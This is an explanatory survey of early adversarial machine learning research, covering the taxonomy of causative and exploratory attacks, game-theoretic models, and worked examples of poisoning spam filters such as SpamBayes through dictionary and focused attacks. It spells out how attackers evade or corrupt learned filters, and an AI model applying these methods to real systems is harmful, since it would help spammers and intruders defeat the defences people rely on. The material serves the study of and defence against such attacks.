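# Early frameworks for the security of machine learning, 2004 to 2012

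## Learning filters, their errors and the first attacks on them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems that face an opponent who gains by making them err. The field took shape between 2004 and 2012, mainly in small research groups at Berkeley, Tübingen and Cagliari. Its first subjects were email spam filters and programs that watch computer networks for break-ins. Both learn from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by people. Learning lets them adapt to change, but it also gives attackers a new target, the learning process. The early frameworks set out what such an attacker can do, what that requires, and how a defender might respond.

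### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a class. The early security work dealt almost entirely with two classes, malicious and benign, and treated malicious as the positive class. A false negative is a malicious input that the classifier lets through, such as a spam message in the inbox. A false positive is a benign input that it blocks, such as a job offer in the spam folder. Some real filters have more than two labels. SpamBayes, a popular spam filter on which the Berkeley group tested its attacks, can also mark a message "unsure". Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) still used two classes in *The security of machine learning*, because they considered the only important distinction in most systems to be between messages the user will see and messages the user never will.

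To build a classifier, a designer collects training data: past inputs, each with a label that gives its true class. Someone has to supply those labels. A person may sort old messages by hand, or an analyst may run a suspect program on a test machine and watch what happens. A learning algorithm then searches a family of candidate functions, Ω, for the one that fits the labelled examples best:

$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f\in\Omega}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in X}\ell\big(y,f(x)\big)+\lambda\,\rho(f)$$

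Here X is the training set, x an input and y its label (1 for malicious, 0 for benign). The loss ℓ measures how far the prediction f(x) falls from the label. A common choice is squared error, (f(x) − y)², which is zero when the prediction is right. If the algorithm minimized the sum alone, it could pick a lookup table that stores every training message with its label, which would make no errors on the training data but be useless on new messages. The second term guards against this with a penalty ρ(f) that grows with the complexity of f. The penalty can be as simple as the sum of the squares of the function's parameters, and λ sets its weight relative to the errors. Statisticians call this regularization.

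A learner consists of a training procedure and the model it produces. In security, it is usually trained more than once. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes periodic retraining on new inputs as typical of spam filtering, network intrusion detection and virus detection. Some learners, called online learners, update continuously. Retraining helps a filter keep up as spam changes, but the new training data arrive through the same channel as the attacks. If a filter retrains on all the mail it receives, anyone who can send it an email can add to its next training set.

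### Spam filters and intrusion detectors

Email users in the 1990s could already buy software that filtered junk by hand-written rules. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) criticized this method in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. They argued that most users cannot write robust rules, and that even good rules need constant tuning because junk mail changes. Worse, a rule gives only a yes or no. Losing a legitimate message usually does far more harm than seeing a piece of junk, and a filter can only account for that difference if it estimates the probability that a message is junk.

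Their own filter got its probability by counting. It reduced each message to a list of features, mostly words, that were present or absent. From mail that people had already sorted, it estimated how often each feature occurs in junk and how often in legitimate mail. The naive Bayes rule then combined the estimates:

$$P(\text{junk}\mid\text{message})\ \propto\ P(\text{junk})\prod_i P(\text{feature}_i\mid\text{junk})$$

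The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, features occur independently of one another. It works well even though this is false of English. To protect legitimate mail, Sahami and colleagues had the filter mark a message as junk only when the probability exceeded 99.9%. They trained it on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that had arrived later. With words as its only features, it caught 94.3% of the junk but still blocked 6.6% of the legitimate mail. After they added about 35 telltale phrases and some 20 other features, such as the type of domain the sender wrote from, it caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail. The improvement is large, but a test on 251 messages cannot establish that the true false-positive rate is zero.

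Five years later, the programmer Paul Graham, whose essays helped to popularize statistical filtering, reported much better figures from a personal mailbox in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003). The filter had let through 4 of about 1,750 spam messages in a month, with five false positives so far among some 7,740 legitimate emails. Graham put little trust in the false-positive figure because the sample was small. Graham's objection to treating the task as ordinary text classification is more relevant to later work. The errors, Graham argued, come from "a live human spammer working actively to defeat your filter". Graham thought spammers had not yet made a serious effort to fool statistical filters, and the essay leaves open what would happen when they did.

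The other standard case is the intrusion detection system, a program that monitors network traffic for signs of a break-in. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used it as their running example in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. Traditionally, an expert wrote rules that defined normal behavior and intrusions, but such rules often miss new kinds of intrusion. A learner trained on known good and known bad traffic can flag activity that departs from the normal even if no expert has described it. Conventional security software also needed people to identify each threat, extract its characteristics and encode them, as Chan and Lippmann (2006) point out in *Machine Learning for Computer Security*.

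Learned classifiers could detect new malicious programs. In the journal issue that Chan and Lippmann introduced, Kolter and Maloof trained classifiers on 1,971 benign and 1,651 malicious programs, then detected roughly 98% of 291 malicious programs that were not in the training data. The classifiers also raised false alarms on 5% of benign programs, which would wear out most administrators.

In intrusion detection, the word "attack" could mean an attempt to compromise a computer system or an attempt to undermine the learner that is supposed to detect intrusions. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues reserved "attack" for the second meaning and used "intrusion" for the first. Gradually teaching the learner to ignore signs of an intrusion, for example, is an attack.

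### What an opponent does to the statistics

Training minimizes errors on old data, while the user wants few errors on new data. The bridge between the two is the stationarity assumption: future inputs follow the same distribution as the training data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a paper from the Cagliari group whose journal version dates from April 2014, split the assumption into two equalities. Write Y for the class, X for the features, and the subscripts tr and ts for training and testing (where "testing" includes real use). Then

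$$p_{\rm tr}(Y)=p_{\rm ts}(Y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\rm tr}(X\mid Y)=p_{\rm ts}(X\mid Y).$$

Training a spam filter on past email relies on the assumption that the share of spam will stay the same and that spam will keep looking the way it did. The usual methods of measuring a classifier's accuracy rely on this assumption too. In k-fold cross-validation, for instance, the designer splits the collected data into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until each part has served as the test. Because every part comes from the same collection, the procedure cannot detect changes that happen after the data is collected.

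An opponent can cause such a change with little effort. Suppose that junk and legitimate mail are equally common, and that a spam message contains three words that are each 20 times as frequent in junk as in legitimate mail. Counting only the words present, naive Bayes puts the odds that the message is junk at 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1. A 99.9% threshold requires odds of 999 to 1, so the filter blocks the message. If the spammer adds two words that are each five times as frequent in legitimate mail, the odds fall to 8,000 / 25, or 320 to 1. That is a probability of about 99.7%, so the message goes through, even though the filter's estimates were accurate for its training mail. The high threshold protects legitimate mail but also helps the spammer, who would have had to add six such words to get past a filter that blocked everything above 50%.

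Data can drift even without an opponent, and statisticians have long had methods for handling this. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that these methods allow the source of the data to change over time but do not allow the change to depend on the classifier, whereas spam changes because of the filter. When a filter blocks a word, spammers break it up with stray punctuation, and when the filter's makers catch up, the spammers move to another trick.

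Chan and Lippmann trace one such exchange between spammers and filter designers from start to finish. Spammers began putting their text inside images, where text-only filters could not read it. Fumera and colleagues ran character recognition on the images and fed the extracted words to the filter. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this often halved the share of image spam that the filter missed. Makers of commercial filters apparently adopted the idea. Spammers then varied the backgrounds and distorted the letters so that people could still read the text but the recognition software could not.

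All these tricks alter the inputs to a trained classifier. An attacker with some control over the training data can also break the stationarity assumption by making that data unrepresentative, so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that learning when this assumption is broken is "the crux of the secure learning problem".

### Security goals and threat models

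The Berkeley group borrowed two terms from computer security to analyze the problem. A security goal is a requirement whose violation partly or wholly compromises something of value. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues named two such goals for a classifier that guards a system. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets, and the availability goal is to keep them from interfering with normal operation. False negatives tend to violate the integrity goal because they let malicious input into the system, while false positives tend to violate the availability goal because the classifier itself turns away legitimate users.

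A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Attackers have different goals. The author of a virus wants a false negative, while an unscrupulous merchant may want false positives, so that a detector mistakes the customers of a competitor's online shop for intruders and the shop loses them.

Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and in many cases has partial or complete information about the training set, perhaps from eavesdropping on the network while the learner was collecting data. They accept that this may overstate what a given attacker knows, but follow the custom in computer security of preferring to overestimate attackers rather than underestimate them.

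If an attacker controls every training example, it is hard to see how the learner could learn anything useful, and every system would fail under that threat model. Early studies therefore mostly examine attackers who control only part of the data, and how large that part must be for an attack to succeed. They also account for practical limits on the attacker. An attacker who can send any message may still not control its label if a careful person assigns it, and routers can alter or reorder the attacker's network packets.

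### From the first attacks to the frameworks

The effort Graham had expected came within a year, from someone on the filters' side. In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming gave a talk at the MIT Spam Conference, "How to beat an adaptive spam filter". According to Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, published later that year, adding random dictionary words to a short spam message had proved ineffective, so Graham-Cumming instead isolated the words that would get a message past one particular filter. Barreno and colleagues describe the method in their 2006 paper: the attacker trains a second statistical filter on feedback from the target, then uses it to find the words that make spam undetectable. Wittel and Wu judged this too laborious against a single user but possibly worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter. In a mailing-list post that February, *spam classification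 breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) attributed the weakness to the filters' naivety, since a word typical of legitimate mail counts in a message's favor wherever it appears. In August 2004 Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest mathematically as a game in which the spammer is penalized for every feature changed, and derived a filter that anticipates the spammer's best move. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that real spammers rarely have the perfect knowledge of the classifier that this game assumes, and studied how an attacker can learn enough about it by sending it queries.

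These works take a narrow view of what can go wrong. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary alters only malicious inputs, only after training, and only to obtain false negatives. In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues begin by asking a wider set of questions, including whether an adversary can manipulate a learning system so that it permits a specific attack, and whether an adversary can degrade it so far that the administrators switch it off. They also ask what defenses exist and how the use of machine learning affects the security of the surrounding system in general. The question about degrading the system covers an attacker missing from the earlier game, who wants the filter to block good mail until its owner stops using it.

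The main frameworks that took up these questions are the following.

- **2006:** Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes, match defenses to them and bound the effort of an attacker who corrupts a simple detector's training.
- **2009:** Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, specify the learner and the attacker's constraints formally, compute the optimal attack and derive an upper limit on the harm it can do.
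- **2010:** Barreno and colleagues extend the 2006 taxonomy, model attack and defense as a game and try out attacks on SpamBayes.
- **2011:** Huang and colleagues add attacks on privacy and examine what limits an attacker's capabilities and knowledge.
- **2014:** Biggio and colleagues build on the Berkeley taxonomy to give designers a general procedure for testing a classifier under simulated attack before they deploy it.

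## The three-axis taxonomy and the game behind it

The Berkeley taxonomy classifies attacks by whether the attacker can influence training, what kind of security violation results, and how specific the attacker's aim is. Barreno and colleagues introduced these three axes in 2006, and each determines part of the formal game that the group added in 2010.

The influence axis separates causative from exploratory attacks. In a causative attack, the attacker controls some of the training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker does not affect training but exploits mistakes the trained classifier makes. The same email can be used in either kind of attack. If a spam filter never retrains, a misspelled advertisement can only get past it or be caught. If the filter retrains on incoming mail, the advertisement also affects the next version. In the doctoral dissertation *Evaluating the Security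 of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) argues that causative attacks are in one sense the more fundamental attacks on learning. Modified inputs can defeat many kinds of system, but only a system that learns from data can end up with a wrong model because of what an attacker fed it. Barreno keeps exploratory attacks in the taxonomy because learned models have regularities of their own, which attackers may be able to exploit.

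The second axis, security violation, is based on the integrity and availability goals. Integrity attacks work through false negatives and availability attacks usually work through false positives, though the group's wording changed from paper to paper. The third axis, specificity, describes the attacker's intent. A targeted attack aims at one input, and an indiscriminate attack aims at a broad class of them. Any of the axes can be a matter of degree, but specificity is the most so, since an attacker may care about one message, ten or ten thousand.

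### Eight classes of attack

The three axes are independent and each has two options, which gives eight classes. In 2006 the group illustrated them with examples from intrusion detection, but gave only one entry for exploratory attacks on availability. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues illustrated all eight with attacks on a spam filter that classifies messages by their words.

| Influence | Specificity | Integrity violation | Availability violation |
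|---|---|---|---|
| Causative | Targeted | Plant harmless mail so that the retrained filter passes one chosen spam message | Plant spam full of ordinary words so that the retrained filter blocks one chosen legitimate message |
| Causative | Indiscriminate | Plant harmless mail so that the retrained filter passes any one of many spam variants | Plant spam full of ordinary words so that the retrained filter blocks much of the legitimate mail |
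| Exploratory | Targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message until it gets through | Flood one chosen person's inbox with replies to forged mail |
| Exploratory | Indiscriminate | Disguise many spam messages and use whichever gets through | Flood any of several inboxes, for example within one organization |

The causative integrity attack works because the filter ignores word order. A spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages that say "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both texts use the same nine different words, so a filter that only checks which words are present cannot tell them apart. Once the filter has trained on the harmless messages as legitimate mail, those words count in the pitch's favor. The spammer has to make sure the filter retrains before the campaign starts. The attack is also harder when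 the pitch needs a word such as "Viagra", which is strong evidence of spam.

To block legitimate mail, the attacker sends messages that are recognizably spam but also contain many words from ordinary email. When the filter trains on them as spam, the ordinary words become evidence of spam too. The main obstacle is getting the messages into the training set, which is often easy because many filters train on all available mail.

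A spammer who cannot influence the filter's training can still misspell telltale words or replace them with rarer synonyms, but needs some way to find out whether a message arrived. Each disguise may make the advertisement less effective, which limits how far the spammer will go. Trying very many variants may also attract attention because of the volume of messages.

The exploratory availability scenario is the least convincing. The attacker sends spam with the victim's address as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills with bounce notices, vacation replies and angry complaints until the real mail is too hard to find. "Targeted" here has to mean aimed at a chosen person, since the flood affects the whole inbox. But the filter makes no mistake, because the replies are not spam and it is right to let them through. Barreno's dissertation has an example that fits the class better. An attacker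 sends intrusions that appear to come from an innocent machine, and the intrusion detector blocks that machine. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that exploratory availability attacks on learners were uncommon. They suspected that attackers who want to deny service but have no control over training can find easier ways to do it.

"Indiscriminate" describes two different goals in this table. In an integrity attack, it means that the attacker will accept any success among many candidates, which is easier than succeeding with a specific target. In an attack that corrupts training to block mail, it means trying to cause many failures at once.

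### The exploratory game

The taxonomy sorts attacks, and the game adds who decides what, and in which order. Both players choose procedures, that is, rules for handling whatever data turn up. In the exploratory game of 2010, the moves are these:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which turns any training set into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E, which determines the distribution of the inputs that the classifier will face.
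3. The game then runs without further choices:

$$X\sim P_T,\qquad f=H(X),\qquad P_E=A_E(X,f),\qquad E\sim P_E$$

$$\text{total cost}=\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C\big(x,f(x),y\big)$$

The training set X is drawn from a fixed and possibly unknown distribution P_T, and f is the classifier trained on X. The attacker's procedure produces a second distribution, P_E. The set E is drawn from P_E and represents the inputs the classifier receives in use. The cost function C assigns a number to each combination of input, decision and true label. Under the stationarity assumption, P_E would equal P_T, but here the attacker chooses P_E to make the cost high.

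In an invented example of the game, the defender chooses naive Bayes as H. The filter considers only the words present in a message and ignores any it never saw in training. It treats spam and legitimate mail as equally likely beforehand, and blocks a message if the product of the words' spam-to-legitimate frequency ratios exceeds 9 to 1.

The attacker sells watches, and the only words in the pitch that suggest spam are "watch", "buy" and "now". For A_E, the attacker chooses to send the pitch to their own mailbox behind the same filter, misspell one word at a time until a version gets through, and then send that version to everyone.

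Now the game runs. The training set X happens to contain 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages, with these counts:

| Word | Spam messages with it | Legitimate messages with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| watch | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| buy | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| now | 30 | 15 | 2 |

The odds for the original pitch are 5 × 4 × 2, or 40 to 1, so the filter blocks it. Misspelling "now" lowers the odds to 20 to 1, and misspelling "buy" lowers them to 10 to 1, so the filter blocks both versions. Replacing "watch" with "w4tch" lowers the odds to 8 to 1, and the message arrives. The attacker sends fifty copies. If C assigns the defender a cost of one unit for each delivered copy, the total cost is 50, compared with 0 for fifty copies of the original pitch.

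The attacker chooses A_E before training, but A_E can still depend on f because the game applies it only after f exists. The defender must commit to H without seeing the attack. How much information about X and f A_E can use depends on the setting. The watch seller learned about f by probing, which means sending it inputs and observing its answers. An attacker who knew X and f completely could have worked out from the table that "watch" was the word to change, without sending any test messages.

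### The causative game

In the causative game, the attacker makes an additional choice in the second move. Besides A_E, the attacker picks a procedure A_T, which determines the distribution of the training data, so the run begins with

$$P_T=A_T,\qquad X\sim P_T,\qquad f=H(X)$$

and continues as before. Taken literally, the formula gives the attacker the entire training distribution. Barreno and colleagues mean it to cover a range of powers, from arbitrary control over some fraction of the examples to a slight bias in how the data come about. Huang and colleagues later wrote both games as one, with exploratory attacks as the case in which the attacker has no training procedure to play.

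A_T runs before there is a classifier to probe, so the attacker must predict what H will do with the planted data. Whether the attacker knows the training algorithm therefore matters a great deal.

Suppose the watch seller plants harmless messages that contain all three words, and the recipients keep them as legitimate mail. After six such messages, "watch" occurs in 10 of 106 legitimate messages, "buy" in 16 and "now" in 21. The ratios drop to about 2.1, 2.7 and 1.5, and the odds that the pitch is spam drop to about 8.5 to 1. The original pitch now gets past the filter with every word spelled correctly, and the planted messages make up less than 3% of the training set.

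A causative attacker controls evaluation data through A_E as well as training data, and can coordinate the two. If the seller plants four messages and leaves the pitch unchanged, the odds that it is spam are about 12.7 to 1, so the filter blocks it. If the seller misspells "now" without planting anything, the odds are 20 to 1 and the filter still blocks it. Doing both lowers the odds to about 7.7 to 1, and the message arrives with its important words intact.

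Some causative attackers have less freedom than this. Someone who corrupts a filter so that it blocks a competitor's orders, for example, cannot write the customers' emails. Huang and colleagues make the same point about their experimental attack on SpamBayes, in which the attacker could plant spam but could not control the legitimate messages that the filter later judged.

### What each axis fixes

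Influence sets the legal moves: A_T is available in a causative attack and absent from an exploratory one. The other two axes set the general shape of the cost function. For an integrity attack, a simple version of it is

$$C(x,f(x),y)=\begin{cases}w(x) & \text{if } y=1 \text{ and } f(x)=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so that only spam that the filter lets through costs the defender anything. For an availability attack, the condition becomes y = 0 and f(x) = 1, a legitimate message that the filter blocks. The weight w(x) expresses specificity. It is large for one message or a few in a targeted attack, and spread over many in an indiscriminate one.

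The watch seller's attack is a targeted integrity attack because w(x) is 1 for versions of one pitch and 0 for all other mail. If the weight moves to a single legitimate message, say an order addressed to a rival shop, and the condition changes to match, the attacker has the same legal moves but a different best choice. Instead of planting harmless messages about watches, the attacker would plant spam containing words likely to appear in the order.

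Because C depends on the input, it can also reflect that a garbled advertisement sells less, by giving "w4tch" a lower weight than "watch". The flood of replies to forged mail fits a cost function less well. The filter classifies every reply correctly, so a cost function that penalizes false positives assigns the flood no cost. The defender could assign a cost to correctly delivered replies, but this would no longer measure the learner's errors.

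### The assumptions behind the game

Barreno and colleagues kept their game simple because they used it to describe attacks and organize defenses, and they did not solve it for either side's best strategy. The game has two players, so rival spammers do not compete, and ordinary correspondents never change what they write.

They also assumed, "for ease of exposition", that each cost to the defender is a similar benefit to the attacker, but said their arguments extend to other cost functions. Barreno's dissertation is more explicit and generally treats the game as zero-sum, meaning the two players' costs always add up to the same value. Such games are easier to analyze, and Barreno defends them as good approximations even though real costs rarely cancel exactly.

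Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer objected to this assumption in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012). An email provider wants to catch spam with almost no false positives, and a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details. These aims conflict but are not exact opposites, since a fraudster gains nothing when the filter blocks a job offer. A defender who prepares for the most damaging opponent may therefore give up accuracy to stop attacks that nobody has a reason to carry out. Brückner and colleagues gave each player a separate cost function and penalized the sender for changing the data. Dalvi and colleagues had also kept the two sides' interests separate in 2004. In their game, the spammer leaves a message alone if the necessary changes would cost more than getting it through is worth.

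The order of moves also matters. In the Berkeley game, the attacker can respond to the trained classifier. In the strongest version of this, the attacker has full information about the model. Brückner and colleagues thought that was usually too pessimistic, since email providers and credit card companies do not publish full details of their defenses. They let both sides move at the same time and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone. This approach requires strong assumptions. Both players must act rationally and know each other's costs, and there must be only one equilibrium, because players who aim at different equilibria can both do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and colleagues spend much of the paper deriving conditions that guarantee a unique equilibrium.

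Dalvi and colleagues had judged equilibria mostly infeasible to compute. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and each way of labelling them all is a different classifier, so five features allow more than four billion classifiers. They instead had the players respond in turn, with the defender adapting to the spammer's best reply to an ordinary filter. The defender therefore moves last, whereas in the Berkeley game the attacker does. For security analysis, the Berkeley order is more cautious, because a filter in use has to withstand spammers who can test messages against it.

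The last two assumptions concern labels. The game has only two classes, and the learner can obtain true labels, both for training and for calculating costs. Even so, careful labelling by hand would stop neither of the two causative spam attacks, because every label in them can already be correct. The recast sales pitch really is harmless, and the messages stuffed with ordinary words really are spam. The attacker does the damage by choosing which correctly labelled examples the learner sees.

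### Repeated play

Real spammers face a filter more than once. In the iterated version of the game, the same moves repeat each round, each player tries to minimize total cost over all rounds, and both know everything that happened in earlier rounds. Barreno's dissertation matches the one-shot game to an attacker who needs a single false negative and the iterated game to one who wants to keep finding them.

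Repeating the game blurs the influence axis's distinction between exploratory and causative attacks, because the learner in the dissertation adds evaluation data from earlier rounds to its training data when it retrains. The fifty "w4tch" messages began as an exploratory attack, but by the next round they are training examples. If users have marked them as spam, "w4tch" now appears in fifty spam messages and no legitimate ones, so the trick stops working. An attacker can also exploit retraining by sending harmless mail in one round to corrupt the classifier in the next.

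Barreno and colleagues also describe a repeated game with a different structure, which they take from the theory of online prediction. The defender runs several classifiers, called experts, and combines their predictions into one. After each round, the defender adjusts how much each expert counts according to its past performance, while the attacker may choose a new data distribution every time. The measure of success is regret, the defender's total cost minus the total cost of the expert that turns out to have been best:

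$$R_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}C(x_k,\hat y_k,y_k)\;-\;\min_{m}\sum_{k=1}^{K}C(x_k,g_{m,k},y_k)$$

Here ŷ_k is the combined prediction in round k, and g_{m,k} is the prediction of expert m. In some versions of this game, the defender can combine the experts so that the average regret, R_K/K, approaches zero as K grows, however good or bad the experts are. The defender then does almost as well as the best expert without knowing in advance which one it will be, and the attacker has to find an attack that works against all of them. If such an attack exists, low regret doesn't help, because the best expert fails too.

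## Causative attacks: corrupting what the system learns from

The invented watch seller got a pitch past the filter by planting six messages in a training set of 200. Real filters train on far more mail, and spammers rarely see the word counts. Between 2006 and 2010, researchers tried causative attacks on more realistic targets: worm signature generators, a popular spam filter, and a traffic monitor for a large network.

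### Misleading the generators of worm signatures

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and a signature is a pattern a filter uses to recognize its traffic. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) presented a system that derives signatures automatically, even for worms that vary their content with every infection attempt. Each signature consists of several separate strings, and one of Polygraph's learners produces signatures that match only traffic containing all of them. A year later, the same researchers showed in *Paragraph* how to exploit this. In their red herring attack, the attacker puts useless extra strings into every early copy of the worm, so the learner includes them in the signature. The attacker then leaves them out, and the worm no longer matches. Their correlated outlier attack targets another of Polygraph's learners, which works much like naive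 Bayes. The attacker adds strings from legitimate traffic to the worm samples, and the filter starts to block legitimate traffic that contains them.

Chung and Mok's allergy attack, also from 2006, makes a different generator, Autograph, block legitimate requests. Autograph looks for machines that behave as if infected, for example by scanning the network, and infers blocking rules from what they send. The attacker scans the network to appear infected, then sends packets that imitate requests for a resource such as a web page. Autograph writes a rule against those requests, and legitimate users can no longer reach the resource.

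### How SpamBayes scores a message

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues pointed out that Newsome and colleagues had not tried the correlated outlier attack on a real system. Nelson's group set out to mount a similar attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Other filters, including BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin, used the same learning method.

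SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and of the message header. It records only whether a token occurs in a message. Each token w gets a raw score based on p_S(w), the share of the spam training messages that contain it, and p_H(w), the share of the legitimate ones that do:

$$P(w)=\frac{p_S(w)}{p_S(w)+p_H(w)}$$

The score is 0 for a token seen only in legitimate mail, 1 for a token seen only in spam, and 0.5 for a token equally frequent in both. Raw scores are unreliable for rare tokens, since a single spam message with an odd word in it would give that word a score of 1. SpamBayes therefore pulls each score toward a neutral value x:

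$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the token. The default settings are x = 0.5 and s = 1, so the neutral value counts as much as one training message. Smoothing also blocks a simple attack, as Nelson (2010) explains in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. Without it, a spammer could have gotten a message past the filter by adding a word with a score of exactly 0.

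To judge a new message E, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the n scores that remain by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests:

$$S(E)=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\log f(w)\Big),\qquad I(E)=\frac{1+S(E)-H(E)}{2}$$

The function χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. If many tokens have low scores, the sum of logarithms is strongly negative and S(E) falls toward 0. H(E) is the same calculation with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w), so it falls toward 0 when many tokens point to spam. The final score I(E) runs from 0 to 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, unsure up to 0.9, and spam above that.

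The unsure label makes errors harder to count. Users have to search for real mail if unsure messages go to a separate folder, or read more spam if they go to the inbox. Nelson and colleagues therefore treated a legitimate message marked unsure as nearly as bad as one marked spam.

### Why the attack emails count as spam

Nelson and colleagues assumed that an attacker can add emails to the training set and write their bodies but not their headers, and that these emails are always labelled as spam. Adding emails was easy wherever a filter retrained on all incoming mail. Careful labelling does not keep the attack emails out, because they really are spam.

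The assumption deliberately limits the attacker. Huang and colleagues thought it hard to trick the individuals and small organizations who ran SpamBayes into marking spam as legitimate, and these users had no reason to corrupt their own filter. Large webmail services are different because some of their account holders are spammers, who can mislabel mail on purpose.

### The dictionary attack

If length is not a concern, the best attack email for making SpamBayes block as much legitimate mail as possible contains every possible token. Adding a word to an attack email does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score almost never lowers the score of a message that contains it. The rare exceptions arise because the filter uses only the most extreme tokens.

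No one can send an email containing every possible word, but an attacker can approximate one with a long word list. This is the dictionary attack, a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability. If the user gives up and switches the filter off, the spammer's advertisements also get through.

To calculate the effect on individual words, suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker adds emails that contain every word in the table below.

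| Word's history in training | Score before | After 10 attack emails | After 100 attack emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 1 legitimate message, no spam | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.985 |
| 10 legitimate messages, no spam | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 legitimate messages, 500 spam | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The common word's score hardly changes, because the attack adds only 100 messages to the 2,500 that already contain it. For the word seen once, 100 of the 101 messages containing it now come from the attacker, and smoothing with the weight of a single message cannot offset that. The word that SpamBayes had never seen ends up with the highest score. The filter ignored it before the attack but now treats it as some of the strongest evidence of spam.

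A legitimate message might have ten words that count toward its score: four common ones at 0.20 and six rare ones, which SpamBayes has seen once, at 0.25. Before the attack, the message scores about 0.04 and reaches the inbox. After 100 attack emails containing all ten words, it scores about 0.96 and goes to the spam folder. If only five of the words were rare, its score after the attack would be about 0.89, just inside the unsure range.

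Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank in popularity, so most of the vocabulary is rare. A given rare word probably will not appear in the next email, but several rare words probably will. Huang and colleagues attribute the success of the attack to this combination. Common words have stable scores that the attacker cannot easily change, but the attacker can change the scores of nearly all the rare words at once.

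SpamBayes scores each word solely from the messages that contain it, so the rest of an attack email does not reduce the weight of the planted evidence. It also ignores the absence of words, so a message that has none of the typical signs of spam is not rated less likely to be spam as a result.

### What the dictionary attack did to the filter

Nelson and colleagues used a public collection of 92,189 emails, 52,790 of them spam, built for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Its legitimate messages come largely from the archives of the energy company Enron. For the main experiment, they sampled 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and trained a filter without attack emails. They then added attack emails step by step and measured the errors on messages held out from training.

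They compared three attacks. The first simulated the ideal email, which contains every possible token. The second used all 98,568 words in the English dictionary of Aspell, a spelling checker. The third used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings from Usenet, an online discussion system. Nelson later added a shorter Usenet list of 25,000 words. The table gives Nelson's results when 101 attack emails made up 1% of the training set.

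| Words in each attack email | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible token | 96% |
| 90,000 from Usenet | 37% |
| 25,000 from Usenet | 19% |
| 98,568 from the Aspell dictionary | 18% |

The Usenet list works better because it includes the slang and misspellings that people write. About 26,600 of its 90,000 words occur in the TREC emails, compared with about 16,100 of the Aspell words. The rest of the Aspell dictionary is wasted on words the victim's correspondents never use. This is also why a Usenet list a quarter the size of the Aspell dictionary did as much damage.

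Barreno and colleagues broke down the errors for smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, where 1% contamination means roughly ten attack emails. With the Usenet list, the filter marked 24% of legitimate mail as spam and 29% as unsure. With the Aspell list the figures were 12% and 23%, still high enough that few people would keep using the filter.

The 1% figure makes the attack seem smaller than it is, because each attack email contains an entire word list. When such emails make up 2% of the messages, the Aspell attack has added about seven times as many tokens as the original training set contained. The obvious defense is to exclude very long messages from training. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the collection had more than 5,000 tokens, but its editors had removed many attachments, so real mail may run longer.

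Nelson doubted that a length limit would be enough, because an attacker can split the dictionary among several emails. At 5,000 words each, 18 emails cover the 90,000-word Usenet list once, and 180 cover it ten times. Those 180 emails would make up less than 2% of a 10,000-message training set, but ten appearances in spam would raise the spam score of a word seen once before from 0.25 to 0.87.

### The focused attack

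An attacker who wants to block a single message does not need a dictionary attack, which is conspicuous. Suppose several companies are bidding for a contract, and one wants the customer to miss a rival's offer. It sends the customer spam containing words the offer is likely to include, such as the names of the rival, its products and its employees. If the offer follows a standard template, its words are easier to guess. When the filter retrains, those words become evidence of spam. Nelson and colleagues call this the focused attack, and in the taxonomy it is a causative, targeted attack on availability. It needs far fewer words than a dictionary attack, and the names it uses may not appear in any dictionary, so they tend to be rare words whose scores are easy to change.

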